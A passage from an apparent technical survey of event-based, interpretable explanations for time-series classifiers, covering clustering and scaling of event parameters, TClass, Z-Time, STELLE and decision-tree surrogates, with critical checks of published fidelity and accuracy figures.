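The silhouette also can't show that the events belong in one group, because computing b requires a second cluster. *Activity Archetypes in Question-and-Answer (Q&A) Websites* (2017), which grouped users by their activity, reports that even a random clustering had a "best" number of clusters, two, with an average silhouette between −0.05 and 0.02. An explanation should therefore report the score as well as the number of clusters. In the same work, K-means and two related algorithms gave the same best number for all 50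 datasets, but such agreement is less likely when the scores are as close as they are for the loud runs.

Computing the score is slow because it uses the distance between every pair of events. If 738 engine recordings (15% of FordA) changed direction as often as pure noise, they would contain about 120,000 rises, which form more than seven billion pairs. Mekonnen and colleagues describe clustering as the most demanding stage of their local method, and in L2GTX they estimate the number of clusters from a subset of the events.

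### Scaling the parameters

Both ways of clustering depend on distances between events, and the parameters of an event have different units. Take three rises, each recorded as (start, duration, slope):

- (10, 5, 0.8), an early steep rise
- (12, 5, 0.05), an early shallow rise
- (40, 5, 0.8), a late steep rise

The straight-line distance between the two early rises is √(2² + 0.75²) = 2.1, and the distance between the two steep ones is 30. K-means with two clusters will group the steep early rise with the shallow one. The cluster's centre will be a rise with a slope of 0.425, which is unlike either.

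Dividing each parameter by its standard deviation, the common remedy, isn't quite enough here. The two early rises are then 2.13 apart and the two steep ones 2.19, so steep and shallow rises are still grouped together. The steep pair would be closer only if a slope difference of 1 counted for more than about 40 time steps, and after the division it counts for 38.7.

The data can't determine how to weigh time against slope, because that depends on what the user considers the same event. One option is to set a tolerance for each parameter. If a delay of five steps matters as much as a slope difference of 0.1, the builder can divide times by 5 and slopes by 0.1. The two steep rises are then 6 apart and the two early rises 7.5 apart, so the steep rises join the same cluster. An explanation should state these tolerances, because they determine which events count as the same.

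Scaling also matters in the support calls. Start times range from 2 to 12 but durations only from 1 to 4, so unscaled K-means groups the runs mainly by start time. That is why it changed Kadous and Sammut's three groups when it started from them. When both parameters are divided by their standard deviations, K-means leaves the groups unchanged.

Kadous and Sammut describe their distance as Euclidean (straight-line) and don't mention scaling the parameters. Neither do the Dublin papers, including the 2023 paper, the 2024 papers on the tree and on the local method, and L2GTX. They standardise the series, which rescales slopes and heights but leaves times and durations in steps. The README for the public code, *A Global Model-Agnostic Rule-Based XAI Method based on Parameterised Event Primitives*, doesn't mention scaling either, and the summary of the research by Mekonnen says only that "an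 appropriate algorithm" clusters the events.

If the group clustered the raw parameters, its rise and fall clusters mostly sort events by start time, because start times in a 96-step heartbeat can differ by more than 90 steps, while the slopes in the published rules are all below 1 in absolute value. The slope in a rule would then be an average over steep and gentle rises that occur at similar times.

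The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Unsupervised Event Detection, Clustering, and Use Case Exposition in Micro-PMU Measurements* (2020), a paper on disturbances in power grids, compared several clustering methods under different similarity measures. Almost all the methods were more accurate with MaxCorr than with the other measures.

### Presence, counts and distances

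Once the clusters are fixed, the builder has to decide what to put in each cell of the event table. Kadous and Sammut's simplest choice is presence, a yes or no. Mekonnen and colleagues instead use the number of events that series i has in cluster j:

D_ij = Σ_k I(E_ik ∈ C_j),

where E_ik is the k-th event of series i, and I is 1 if that event belongs to cluster C_j and 0 if it doesn't. For the support calls, column B would contain 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 1 instead of no, yes, yes, no, no and yes.

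Counts are useful when nearly every series has an event in every cluster. In the poor K-means result with nine early runs in one cluster, all six calls have an early run, so the presence of one doesn't help classify the customer. The counts are 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2, and they separate the classes perfectly. When noisy series have dozens of rises each and there are only a few clusters, almost every row would have "yes" in every column. Mekonnen and colleagues say that counts noticeably improved their decision trees, particularly on some datasets, but give no figures for the comparison.

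The disadvantage is that a small reversal can split one rise into two and so push a series over a threshold in the tree, while presence often stays the same.

Kadous and Sammut also offer a graded measure of how firmly an event belongs to its region:

D = log₂(d₂ / d₁),

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest centre and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. On the boundary between two regions D is 0, and at a centre it is infinite. With B at (4, 1), the late runs (9, 4), (12, 3) and (9, 3) score 2.3, 2.0 and 2.4 for region C. A new run at (7, 2) would belong to B with a score of only 0.05. A presence table would give it a full "yes" for B, although a tiny shift would move it to C.

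With this measure, the tree learner can set a cut-off, such as D > 1, instead of accepting everything up to the boundary. Kadous and Sammut say this makes classification more robust and allows decision boundaries with more complex shapes. The builder needs a cap for infinite scores, a value for series with no event in the region, and a rule for series with several. The condition is also harder to put into words, because it depends on the distances to two centres. Moving B can change an event's score for C even if the event and C stay in place.

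### A cluster's centre and its region

A tree tests whether an event lies in a region, but the printed rule usually describes only the region's centre. For example, region C is described as "a loud run starting around segment 10 and lasting about 3.33 segments". Kadous and Sammut point out that a reader can't tell whether "around 10" means 9 to 11 or 5 to 15.

Their remedy is a bounding box, the smallest range of each parameter that contains all the training events in the region. For the three runs in C, the box covers starts between segments 9 and 12 and durations of 3 or 4, which are the ranges in the printed rule.

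The classifier still uses the nearest centre, as Kadous and Sammut warn, so its label can differ from the printed rule's. A loud run that starts at segment 7 and lasts five segments is outside both ranges, so a supervisor following the printed rule would call the customer happy. But the run is 3.4 from C, 4.5 from A and 5.0 from B, so the classifier assigns it to C and predicts an angry customer. Region C has no outer edge, and even a single loud segment at segment 20 belongs to it.

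A box can also include events that belong to another region. The runs in A start at segments 2 to 4 and last 2 to 4 segments. A new run at (4, 2) falls inside that box but is closer to B. *Logic-based Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data* (2016) describes the same difficulty in turning clusters into logical formulas. The tightest box around a cluster may contain points that the clustering algorithm would label differently, so a point can get more than one label.

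L2GTX gives the mean and standard deviation of an event's parameters instead of a box. For region C, this would be a start of 10 ± 1.4 and a duration of 3.3 ± 0.5. The mean is less sensitive than a box to one extreme event, but a reader who treats 8.6 to 11.4 as the limits for the start would reject the angry run at segment 12, one of the three runs the summary describes.

The gap between the printed ranges and the nearest-centre rule is widest when a cluster is large and varied, as with the heartbeat rule that counts 13 rises "from time 70 to 71". The most direct solution is to make the classifier or surrogate use the printed ranges, with a separate column for events that fit none of them. If that lowers fidelity too much, the builder can apply both methods to new series and report how often the resulting labels differ.

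### Checking that the clusters are stable

A cluster is worth naming only if it would appear again in a slightly different analysis. The random starting centres and the particular series in the sample can both change it.

To test how much the clusters depend on the starting centres, the builder clusters the same events with several random seeds and compares the results. The cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the builder has to compare pairs of events. Two clusterings agree on a pair if both put the events in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters. The adjusted Rand index, one of several measures listed in the power-grid paper, rescales this agreement so that identical clusterings score 1 and chance agreement scores 0 on average.

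The two K-means results for the loud runs agree on 46 of the 66 pairs, or 70%, but the adjusted index is only 0.42. A single number can hide one unstable cluster among several stable ones, so matching the clusters and calculating a Jaccard index for each is also useful. This index is the number of events two matched clusters share divided by the number in at least one of them. The late cluster has three runs in one result and two of the same runs in the other, so its index is 0.67.

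To test how much the clusters depend on the sample, the builder must leave out or resample whole series, because events from one series aren't independent. The builder chooses K again and clusters each new sample, then assigns the same events to the centres from each run so that the results can be compared. The builder should also compare the centres and printed ranges. If call 3 is left out of the support calls and the groups otherwise stay the same, C's centre moves from (10, 3.33) to (9, 3.5) and its range of start times shrinks from "9 to 12" to exactly 9. The nearest-centre rule still labels call 3 as angry, but the printed rule no longer does.

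These checks are needed even when fidelity is stable. Mekonnen and colleagues ran the L2GTX experiments with three random seeds and reported how much the fidelity varied, but not whether the runs produced the same clusters. In the support calls, a tree that tests B and a tree that tests C have identical fidelity but give different explanations. The builder should therefore refit the surrogate after each new clustering and record which events it uses and how well it fits.

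## Using the events as the classifier itself

With the event table, a user can train a readable model on the true labels and use it instead of a neural network to classify new series. The user can also keep the network and fit a surrogate to its outputs.

In the first case the rules are the decision procedure. There is no second model to match, so nobody has to measure fidelity. Anyone who applies the rules by hand to a new heartbeat gets the classifier's label, but only if the printed wording matches the test the program runs. The printed ranges for the support calls did not match it.

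A readable classifier built from events doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, including its mistakes. A user who is free to choose between the two needs to know how much less accurate the readable classifier is.

### The TClass experiments

Kadous and Sammut measured this in 2005 with their program, TClass. It builds the event table with their class-based search for regions, then adds columns for the whole series, such as each channel's mean. A standard learning program then fits a classifier to the table. Two of the learning programs they tried produce classifiers a person can read, a decision tree and a decision list (if-then rules tried in order).

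Other versions combine many trees. Boosting trains trees one after another, each time giving more weight to the series that earlier trees misclassified. TClass can also repeat its random search for regions, train a classifier on each resulting table and combine their predictions by voting.

Kadous and Sammut compared all of these with two methods that don't use events. The first, segment means, divides each channel into equal parts and records the average of each part. The second, a hidden Markov model, treats a series as passing through a few hidden states, each with its own typical values. They tried 20 versions of the first and 32 of the second and generally reported whichever had the lowest test error. They point out that this favours the baselines.

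They used four datasets:

- Cylinder-bell-funnel, with 266 newly generated series for each of the three classes.
- TTest, an artificial dataset they designed to be harder, with three classes of 333 series and three channels. The events vary in timing, length and height, every reading carries noise, and in each class one channel contains only meaningless random line segments.
- Auslan (Australian sign language), with 2,565 recordings of 95 signs. According to UCI's *High-quality recordings of Australian sign language signs*, one native signer supplied all 27 recordings of each sign, through gloves with 22 channels.
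- 500 ECG recordings with 15 channels and seven diagnoses: normal, three kinds of enlarged heart and three kinds of infarction. The diagnoses came from independent medical evidence, such as surgery. This is a different and harder dataset than ECG200.

The table gives the percentage of test series that each method labelled wrongly. For the ECGs, Kadous and Sammut first used one clean beat per recording, then all the beats.

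| Dataset | Single tree | Decision list | Boosted trees | Voting | Segment means | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder-bell-funnel | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TTest | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Auslan | 14.5 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 12.9 |
| ECG, one beat | 51.4 | 45.2 | 35.4 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| ECG, all beats | 45.5 | 41.9 | 32.9 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 33.5 |

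### What the readable versions gave up

The single tree always did worse than the vote, by 2 to 19 percentage points, and Kadous and Sammut describe the classifiers as "either comprehensible or accurate". On Auslan, the tree gave about 370 wrong labels, compared with 54 for the vote. The Auslan tree wasn't very readable either, with about 133 leaves on average, and Kadous and Sammut concede that such a tree is hard to understand. The vote combined 11 classifiers, so even if each were a single tree of that size, there would be more than 1,400 leaves to read.

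On the ECGs, the single tree trained on one beat was wrong more than half the time, compared with 69% for always choosing the most common diagnosis. The best voting version had an error rate of 28.0%, close to that of the median cardiologist (29.7%) and a vote of 100 neural networks (28.6%). Those networks used features that took another researcher at least three years to develop. A panel of cardiologists did better, with an error rate of 25.2%.

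The events are only partly responsible for the good results. Segment means were perfect on cylinder-bell-funnel, where one long event fills half the series on average and taking means removes the noise without hiding the shape. They also came within half a point of the best ECG result, well inside the margin of error. They did worst on TTest, where the events shift and stretch and some channels are distractions. Even the single tree beat them there. The whole-series columns also help. In earlier work by Kadous, the highest and lowest positions of the right hand were enough to identify almost 30% of the Auslan signs, compared with about 1% by guessing. The TClass results don't separate the contribution of the events from that of these columns.

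The Auslan figures also come from only one signer, so errors on a new signer could be much higher. The signer recorded each sign three times on each of nine days, and Kadous and Sammut don't mention keeping each day's recordings together when they split the data. The training set may therefore contain near-copies of a test recording, made on the same day.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from poorly chosen regions rather than from readability itself. Boosting cut the Auslan error from 14.5% to 6.4%, and voting over repeated searches cut it to 2.1%. Kadous and Sammut took the gain from voting as a sign that a single random search is weak, and they suggested involving the learner in choosing the regions.

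Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025) do something similar with a neural network in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*. Their system, NeurRL, cuts each series into overlapping pieces of fixed length, groups similar pieces into patterns, and learns rules such as "pattern 1 occurs in the first region and pattern 4 in the third". It adjusts the groups and the rules together during training, so a misclassified series can change both. But the patterns have no names, so a reader can interpret them only by their average level and direction. The network also computes with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, while the printed rules are all-or-nothing, so the rules can classify a series differently from the network, a mismatch that a readable classifier was supposed to avoid.

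### Comparing the rules with known answers

A rule can have low error and still use the wrong events. TTest allows a direct check because Kadous and Sammut built its classes. When they removed the noise but kept the shifts, stretching and meaningless channels, TClass learned a tree that they call a perfect answer. The tree identifies class C by a rise in the first channel and class A by a steep fall in the middle of the series, and it uses the fewest tests that can separate three classes.

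For the data with the noise turned back on, the paper shows a decision list that uses different events. It assigns class B when there is a peak and no deep trough in the second channel, and class C when there is a deep trough in the third. As with the support calls, more than one description fits the data, so an event that the rules leave out may still be important.

For real data, Kadous and Sammut trained TClass to separate the sign "thank" from the other 94 signs and compared the result with the entry in an Auslan dictionary. The learned list works roughly like this:

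1. If the right hand doesn't turn palm up early on, the sign isn't "thank". This excludes about 92% of the training recordings.
2. If the hand moves horizontally or towards the body, the sign isn't "thank".
3. If the ring finger is nearly straight on average and the left hand doesn't move horizontally, the sign is "thank".

Kadous and Sammut judged that the list compares favourably with the dictionary. It is easy to follow, but most of it describes what "thank" is not, and nobody could learn to make the sign from it. It only has to exclude 94 other signs, while Auslan has about 4,000. The ring-finger condition is an average over the whole recording, so it isn't an event. Kadous and Sammut give no error rate for the list. One would be useful, because "thank" makes up about 1% of the recordings and a rule that never predicted "thank" would be right 99% of the time.

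Their ECG example is more convincing. The rule for right ventricular hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart's right side, includes a very low minimum in one channel and characteristic peaks in two others. A manufacturer's guide to its ECG software describes matching signs, and a separate statistical analysis had already ranked that minimum as the most informative feature. Kadous and Sammut show this comparison for only one of the seven diagnoses.

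### Z-Time and the order of events

Lee, Lindgren and Papapetrou (2023), in *Z-Time*, built a classifier from the relations between events, which TClass's general-purpose event types don't record. It has four steps:

1. Label every value in a channel as, for example, low, middle or high. Do the same for averages over short windows, for the changes from one step to the next, and for the changes in those changes.
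2. Join neighbouring values with the same label into an interval. The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 might become "a" from step 1 to step 3 and "b" from step 4 to step 5.
3. For each pair of labels, count how many intervals with the first label have a later interval with the second, one that overlaps them, or one that covers exactly the same steps.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the counts.

A run of "high" changes is a steep rise, so some of these intervals are close to the events in earlier sections. The relations can link intervals in different channels, as in "a steep rise in channel 1, then a low stretch in channel 2", but they don't record the delay between the two intervals.

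Lee and colleagues found no black-box classifier that was significantly more accurate than Z-Time on 20 multivariate datasets, but 20 datasets are too few to detect a moderate difference reliably. On 112 univariate datasets, the readable classifiers were less accurate than the black boxes, and Z-Time was significantly less accurate than even an older classifier based on shapelets.

Z-Time's readability has limits too. It uses ten versions of each channel and three labels for each version, so a two-channel series has 60 labels and up to 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 possible columns. The linear classifier keeps the weights small but rarely makes any of them exactly zero, so a decision can be the sum of thousands of terms. Lee and colleagues print the five most important relations for each dataset they discuss, which only summarize the decision procedure.

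One of Lee and colleagues' artificial datasets shows how much such a summary can miss. Its two classes differ only in which of two channels peaks first. Z-Time classified every test series correctly, while two competing readable methods averaged 62.5% and 65.1% accuracy. But only the first of Z-Time's top five relations involves both channels. The other four relate channel 1 to itself, so they can't capture the order of the two peaks. For a harder version with four channels, the paper prints the same five relations as for a two-channel dataset of Brazilian sign language, presumably by mistake. Perfect accuracy on a dataset with planted events is therefore not evidence that the printed features describe those events.

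### STELLE and temporal logic

STELLE, a newer system, gives its explanations as formulas in signal temporal logic. In *Guided by Stars*, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) call it interpretable by design. One of its explanations, for a gesture recording, is F_[30,40](x₁ ≥ 2.156). This means that channel x₁ reaches at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40, which is as easy to check on a chart as a peak.

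STELLE classifies a series with a small neural network, not by testing that formula. It first calculates how well the series aligns with each formula in a fixed, randomly generated collection. It multiplies each alignment score by a measure of how unusual the series would be for the other classes, and the network uses the results to choose a class. To explain the choice, STELLE separately estimates how much each formula contributed to the network's output. It keeps the most important formulas, adjusts their thresholds, negates any that are false for the series, simplifies them and joins them with "and". The printed formula can therefore differ from anything the network used.

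The rules for whole classes depend less on the classifier, because Ferfoglia and colleagues build them from the true labels of the training series. They do this so that the rules reflect the classes and not the model's biases, but someone who wants to understand the model needs to see those biases. On BasicMotions, a dataset of human movements, the classifier was 96% accurate, but the class rules recognised only half of the series they should have. On an epilepsy dataset, the rules recognised about 75% and averaged around 100 symbols each, even after simplification.

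STELLE is also less accurate than the best competing method. Ferfoglia and colleagues reported an average of 64% on ten multivariate datasets. Ferfoglia's later *Interpretable Time Series Classification via Temporal Logic Embeddings* reports an average of 73%, which ranks STELLE 13th among 21 methods. But the ten accuracies listed there average 68%, which would rank it 19th. The best method averaged 80%. The competing methods' figures come from a 2021 benchmark, so the gap between STELLE and current black boxes may be wider.

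### Readable rules for the heartbeats

Ferfoglia also tested STELLE on ECG200, where it was 80% accurate, compared with an average of 87% for standard black boxes. Its rule for the infarction class separated only 53.1% of the beats correctly, which Ferfoglia attributes to the many different ways infarctions distort a heartbeat.

The class names appear to be swapped, though. Ferfoglia counts 62 correctly classified infarctions among 100 test beats, but the full ECG200 dataset has only 67 infarctions in 200 beats. If the names are swapped, the class without a common rule is the normal one, and the medical explanation is for the wrong patients, even though the formulas were readable.

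The same comparison includes TemporalRule, a system that learns a single temporal-logic rule to separate two classes. It reached 89% on ECG200, slightly above the black-box average. Its printed rule is

(x_D < 0.16) U_[22,27] (0.41 ≤ x_D < 0.91),

where x_D is the slope and U means "until". In words, a slope below 0.16 gives way, between steps 22 and 27, to a slope between 0.41 and 0.91. This is very nearly an event description: a steep rise begins between steps 22 and 27. Ferfoglia objects that clinicians look at shapes and not at rates of change, but a steep rise is a shape that anyone can find on the trace.

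Another system, NSTSC, reached 87% with a rule that sets upper limits on the measurements at steps 32, 37, 38 and 39. Its accuracy is about the same, but a reader learns much less from four separate limits than from one rise. On a test set of 100 beats, the difference between 87% and 89% is only two beats, too few to conclude that TemporalRule is more accurate than the black boxes. Still, TemporalRule's result shows that a user of ECG200 may not need a neural network.

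By contrast, the readable classifiers were less accurate than the black boxes on EOGVerticalSignal, a dataset of eye movements. STELLE reached 58% accuracy and TemporalRule only 46%, while the black boxes averaged 69%. A user should train a readable classifier and a black box on the same series and count the extra errors before deciding which to deploy. On data like the eye movements, the readable classifier would mislabel at least 11 more series in every 100, and many users will keep the black box and try to explain it.

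## Explaining a whole classifier with a decision tree over events

For users who keep the black-box network, Mekonnen and colleagues trained a decision tree on the event table to predict the network's labels. Their 2023 study covers one network and three datasets, and their 2024 study covers two networks and four datasets.

### From test series to printed rules

The 2024 method has six steps, shown here with the numbers for ECG200:

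1. Train the network on 60% of the beats, use another 15% to decide when to stop training, and keep the remaining 25% (50 beats) for testing.
2. Extract the rises, falls, peaks and troughs from the 50 test beats.
3. Cluster each type of event with K-means, count each beat's events in every cluster, and join the four tables of counts into one event table.
4. Run the 50 beats through the network and record the label it gives each one.
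5. Train a decision tree on 70% of the rows (35 beats), with the network's labels as the target, and prune it.
6. Compare the tree with the network on the other 15 beats, and print each branch of the tree as a rule.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) applies the same method to a model that classifies the nodes of a graph, and counts any disagreement between the tree and the model as an error in the rules.

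Building the tree from test series is sensible because a network usually makes few mistakes on the series it trained on, so a tree built from those would show little about its errors. However, the test sample is very small. The tree needs only the network's labels, so a builder can add any series the network can process, with or without a true label. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) compared five rule extractors for tabular data, three of which generate extra inputs and label them with the network. Random values wouldn't look like a heartbeat, so for ECG200 the extra series would have to be new recordings or altered copies of real ones.

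The clustering in step 3 uses all 50 beats, including the 15 held out later. This probably has little effect on the results because the clustering ignores the labels, but a strict test would compute the cluster centres from only the 35 training beats.

To grow the tree, a program tries every column and every threshold and keeps the split that best separates the labels. A common score is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of class c in a group; it is 0 when the whole group has one label. Suppose the network labelled 23 of the 35 beats normal and 12 infarction, which gives an impurity of 0.45. A split on one count puts 15 normal beats in one group and the remaining 8 normal beats and all 12 infarctions in the other. The average impurity, weighted by group size, drops to 0.27. The program then splits the mixed group again, and so on.

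Left alone, this continues until the tree fits every quirk of the 35 beats. Mekonnen and colleagues used cost-complexity pruning, which keeps the version of the tree with the lowest value of

error on the training series + α × number of leaves,

where a leaf is an end point that assigns a label. If error means the share of mislabelled beats, a split that corrects six of the 35 survives unless α exceeds 0.17, while a split that corrects one survives only if α is below 0.03. So α sets how long the explanation will be, and Mekonnen and colleagues had a program choose it.

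### Five measures

They judged the trees by five measures. Here N is the number of series in the comparison.

- Fidelity is the number of series on which the tree and the network give the same label, divided by N.
- Accuracy is the number of series the tree labels correctly, divided by N.
- Robustness is the share of series whose label from the tree stays the same after a small disturbance δ that doesn't change the network's label: R = (1/N) Σ I[g(x_n) = g(x_n + δ)], where g is the tree and I is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if not.
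- Depth is the number of tests on the longest path through the tree.
- The number of nodes counts the tests and the leaves. A tree with two-way splits has one more leaf than it has tests, so n nodes make (n + 1)/2 rules.

Fidelity measures how well the tree approximates the network, but Mekonnen and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of this. A perfect surrogate for a network that is 87% accurate would also be 87% accurate, and a higher score would mean that it had failed to copy some of the network's mistakes. In the 2023 study, the network classified 76.0% of heartbeats correctly and its tree 80.0%. That improvement would be useful if the tree were meant to replace the network, but it is a flaw in a tree meant to explain it.

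A tree that explains nothing can still score well on robustness and size. A tree with no tests has one node and a depth of zero, and its robustness is 1 because it gives every series the same label. Its fidelity can also be high. In Vilone and Longo's experiments on credit-card defaults, one extractor produced a single rule that gave every customer the same label, and it agreed with the neural network on 92.5% of them.

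### The 2024 results

The table gives the averages over repeated runs:

| Dataset and network | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Robustness | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200, FCN | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 3 | 10 |
| ECG200, LSTM-FCN | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 4 | 10 |
| GunPoint, FCN | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 4 | 12 |
| GunPoint, LSTM-FCN | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 4 | 12 |
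| FordA, FCN | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 8 | 42 |
| FordA, LSTM-FCN | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 8 | 41 |
| FordB, FCN | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 8 | 42 |
| FordB, LSTM-FCN | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 7 | 37 |

The 2023 version had similar fidelity, 86% to 88%, but it also gave the tree columns describing the whole series, such as its mean and highest value.

The trees for heartbeats and hand movements have five or six rules, which a person can read in a minute. The engine trees average about 20 rules, and the longest rule combines seven or eight conditions, each based on the number of events in a cluster. Their size also varies widely. For FordA with the FCN, the standard deviation is 34 nodes, so a tree one standard deviation above the average has 76 nodes, or about 38 rules. Mekonnen and colleagues blame the automatic choice of α and suggest choosing it by hand, considering both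 size and accuracy. The 2026 work on graphs avoids the problem by fixing the depth in advance.

A shorter tree will usually match the network less well, but the loss can be modest. On a census dataset, Vilone and Longo's most faithful extractor agreed with the network on 98% of people, using 1,152 rules with an average of 16.5 conditions each. Another extractor reached 90% with nine rules. Anyone who publishes an event tree could report fidelity for trees of several sizes, so that readers can see how much the extra rules improve it.

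The robustness results are weaker. On ECG200 with the FCN, a disturbance too small to change the network's label changed the tree's label for 22% of the beats. If fidelity and robustness were measured on the same beats, the tree's fidelity on the disturbed beats is between 0.67 and 0.89. It falls to 0.67 if every change breaks an agreement with the network, and stays at 0.89 if half of the changes repair existing disagreements. Mekonnen and colleagues don't give the size of the disturbance, δ, so we can't tell whether real recording noise would have the same effect.

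### How high is a fidelity of 0.89?

A tree that always answers "normal" is right on about 67% of the ECG200 beats, but its fidelity is the share of beats that the network also calls normal. A network that mislabels 13% of the beats could call anywhere from 54% to 80% of them normal. If it makes equally many mistakes in each direction, the tree's fidelity is also about 67%.

Fidelity is easier to compare across datasets after subtracting this baseline b:

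(fidelity − b) / (1 − b).

The rescaled score is 0 for the constant answer and 1 for perfect agreement. The trees for ECG200, the heartbeat dataset, have the highest fidelity in the table, but their rescaled score is only 0.67. The FordA trees have the lowest fidelity, but because FordA's two classes are nearly equal in size, their rescaled score is also 0.67.

The ECG200 figures also rest on very few beats per run. Agreement on 89% of 15 beats is about 13 beats, compared with 10 for always predicting "normal". One beat changes the fidelity by almost 0.07, which is about the reported standard deviation of 0.06. Many runs give a reliable average, but each run trains a new network and a new tree, and a user gets only one such pair. If that tree agrees with its network on 13 of 15 beats, a 95% confidence interval for its fidelity runs from 0.60 to 0.98, which includes the score for always predicting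 "normal". The engine datasets have many more series per run. FordA leaves about 221 for the comparison, enough to estimate one tree's fidelity to within about 0.05.

These figures don't show that events are a good choice of vocabulary. A tree over the averages of ten equal segments might match the networks just as well, and segment averages did nearly as well as events in Kadous and Sammut's ECG experiments. Mekonnen acknowledges in the 2025 overview of the research that the study makes no comparison with existing methods. A builder can compare the event tree with a segment-average tree in an afternoon, using the same network, split and pruning.

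### Checking the figures against each other

Fidelity, the network's accuracy and the tree's accuracy constrain one another. When the tree mislabels a series, either it disagrees with the network or it agrees with the network on a mistake. The first happens on at most a share 1 − fidelity of the series, and the second on at most a share 1 − network accuracy. The tree's error rate can't exceed the sum of the two, so

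tree accuracy ≥ fidelity + network accuracy − 1.

This holds for any number of classes. It also holds for averages over many runs, because it holds in every run.

For GunPoint, the tree's fidelity to the FCN is 0.88 and the FCN's accuracy is 0.99, so the tree's accuracy must be at least 0.88 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.87, but Mekonnen and colleagues report 0.74. With the LSTM-FCN, the bound is 0.86 and they report 0.73. Rounding can account for only 0.015 of the gap, so the three figures for each classifier cannot all describe the same test series. If the accuracies of the FCN and its tree are right, the fidelity is at most 0.75, not 0.88. The 2023 results for cylinder-bell-funnel also violate the bound, by a smaller margin. The tree's accuracy should be at least 87.8 + 98.0 − 100 = 85.8%, but the reported accuracy is 83.7%.

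The other six rows of the 2024 table satisfy the bound, and they answer a more interesting question. A tree could reach a high fidelity merely by describing the true classes well, because the network is usually right. On FordA, the true labels themselves match the FCN's labels 90% of the time, more often than the tree's labels do. What distinguishes a surrogate from a good classifier is whether it repeats the network's mistakes. With two classes, the share of series that both of them mislabel is

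(fidelity + 1 − network accuracy − tree accuracy) / 2.

For ECG200 with the FCN, the share of heartbeats that both the tree and the network mislabel is (0.89 + 0.13 − 0.79)/2 = 0.115. The network mislabels 0.13 of the heartbeats, so the tree repeats almost nine in ten of its mistakes. Across the six rows, this proportion ranges from about 68% to 88%. If the figures describe the same series, this is the best evidence in the study that the trees reproduce the networks' behavior and not just the classes. It isn't conclusive, because some heartbeats are hard to classify, and a tree trained on the true labels might get many of the same ones wrong. Training such a tree and computing the same proportion for it would show how much of the overlap comes from copying the network.

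### What the heartbeat rule tests

Mekonnen and colleagues print three rules from one of the ECG200 trees:

| Rises "from time 70 to 71" | Falls "from time 23 to 29" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| average value 0.79, ≤ 12.5 | average value −0.07, ≤ 3.5 | infarction |
| average value 0.93, > 12.5 | average value −0.07, < 3.5 | normal |
| average value 0.79, > 12.5 | not used | normal |

The full condition of the last rule is "increases from time 70 to 71 with average value 0.79 > 12.5". Read literally, it compares 0.79 with 12.5, so it is never true. A reader who skips the puzzling number sees only one steep rise at one moment.

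In fact, 12.5 is a threshold on the number of events in the cluster. The test is whether the beat has more than 12 rises in a region of the parameter space whose centre is a one-step rise at step 70. A smooth beat with a single jump at step 70 and no more than three of the gentle falls seems to satisfy the "normal" rule, but its count is 1, so the tree labels it an infarction.

The printed list has other defects. If 0.93 is a misprint for 0.79, the second rule is redundant, because the third rule already labels as normal every beat that the second rule covers. If 0.93 refers to another cluster, a beat can satisfy the first two rules at once and receive both labels. On either reading, some beats with 12 or fewer of the rises and four or more of the falls get no label. A decision tree gives every series exactly one label. The most likely correction is to reverse both inequalities in the second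 rule, which would label the unlabelled beats normal.

Rewritten to say what the tree tests, the rules are:

- Find every rise in the beat. Count those whose start, duration and slope are closer to (70, 1, 0.79) than to the centre of any other cluster of rises.
- Find every fall, and count those closest to (23, 6, −0.07) in the same way.
- If there are 13 or more such rises, the tree predicts that the network will label the beat normal.
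- If there are 12 or fewer such rises and 3 or fewer such falls, it predicts infarction.
- If there are 12 or fewer such rises and 4 or more such falls, the printed rules give no prediction.

This wording is exact but clumsy. A cardiologist could instead be told that "the network usually labels a beat normal if it has at least 13 short rises between steps s and e", where s and e are the earliest and latest starts in the cluster. The paper doesn't give these values, but whoever built the tree can look them up.

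"At least 13" may also be more precise than the data justify. Tree learners usually place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training series. A threshold of 12.5 could come from beats with 12 and 13 rises, or from beats with 10 and 15 rises and none in between. With only 35 beats, such a gap could easily occur. One of the 2023 thresholds is exactly 11.0, which means that no training beat had a count of 11 if the threshold was placed this way. A builder can print the two neighbouring counts beside the threshold to show how precise it is.

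Counts are also sensitive to small reversals, which may be one reason why the heartbeat trees changed their labels so often under small disturbances.

The 2023 rules for ECG200 use a cluster of troughs at step 66. They classify a beat with up to 11 of these troughs as normal, and a beat with either 12 to 20 or 21 or more as an infarction. The test that separates the last two groups doesn't change the classification, and deleting it would cut the tree from five nodes to three.

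A larger problem is that the two sets of rules seem to conflict. A rise starts at every trough, so a beat with many small rises around step 70 normally has about as many troughs there. Yet the 2023 tree classifies beats with many troughs as infarctions, and the 2024 tree classifies beats with many rises as normal. The trees explain different networks, which could have learned different things, and the two clusters may cover different stretches or heights of the beat. One of the papers may also have swapped the class names, as Ferfoglia's results for the same dataset appear to do. The printed rules don't give enough information to tell what explains the conflict. A reader could check whether jagged beats tend to be the healthy ones if the papers also gave the cluster ranges and the number of beats of each class at every leaf.

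### After the single tree

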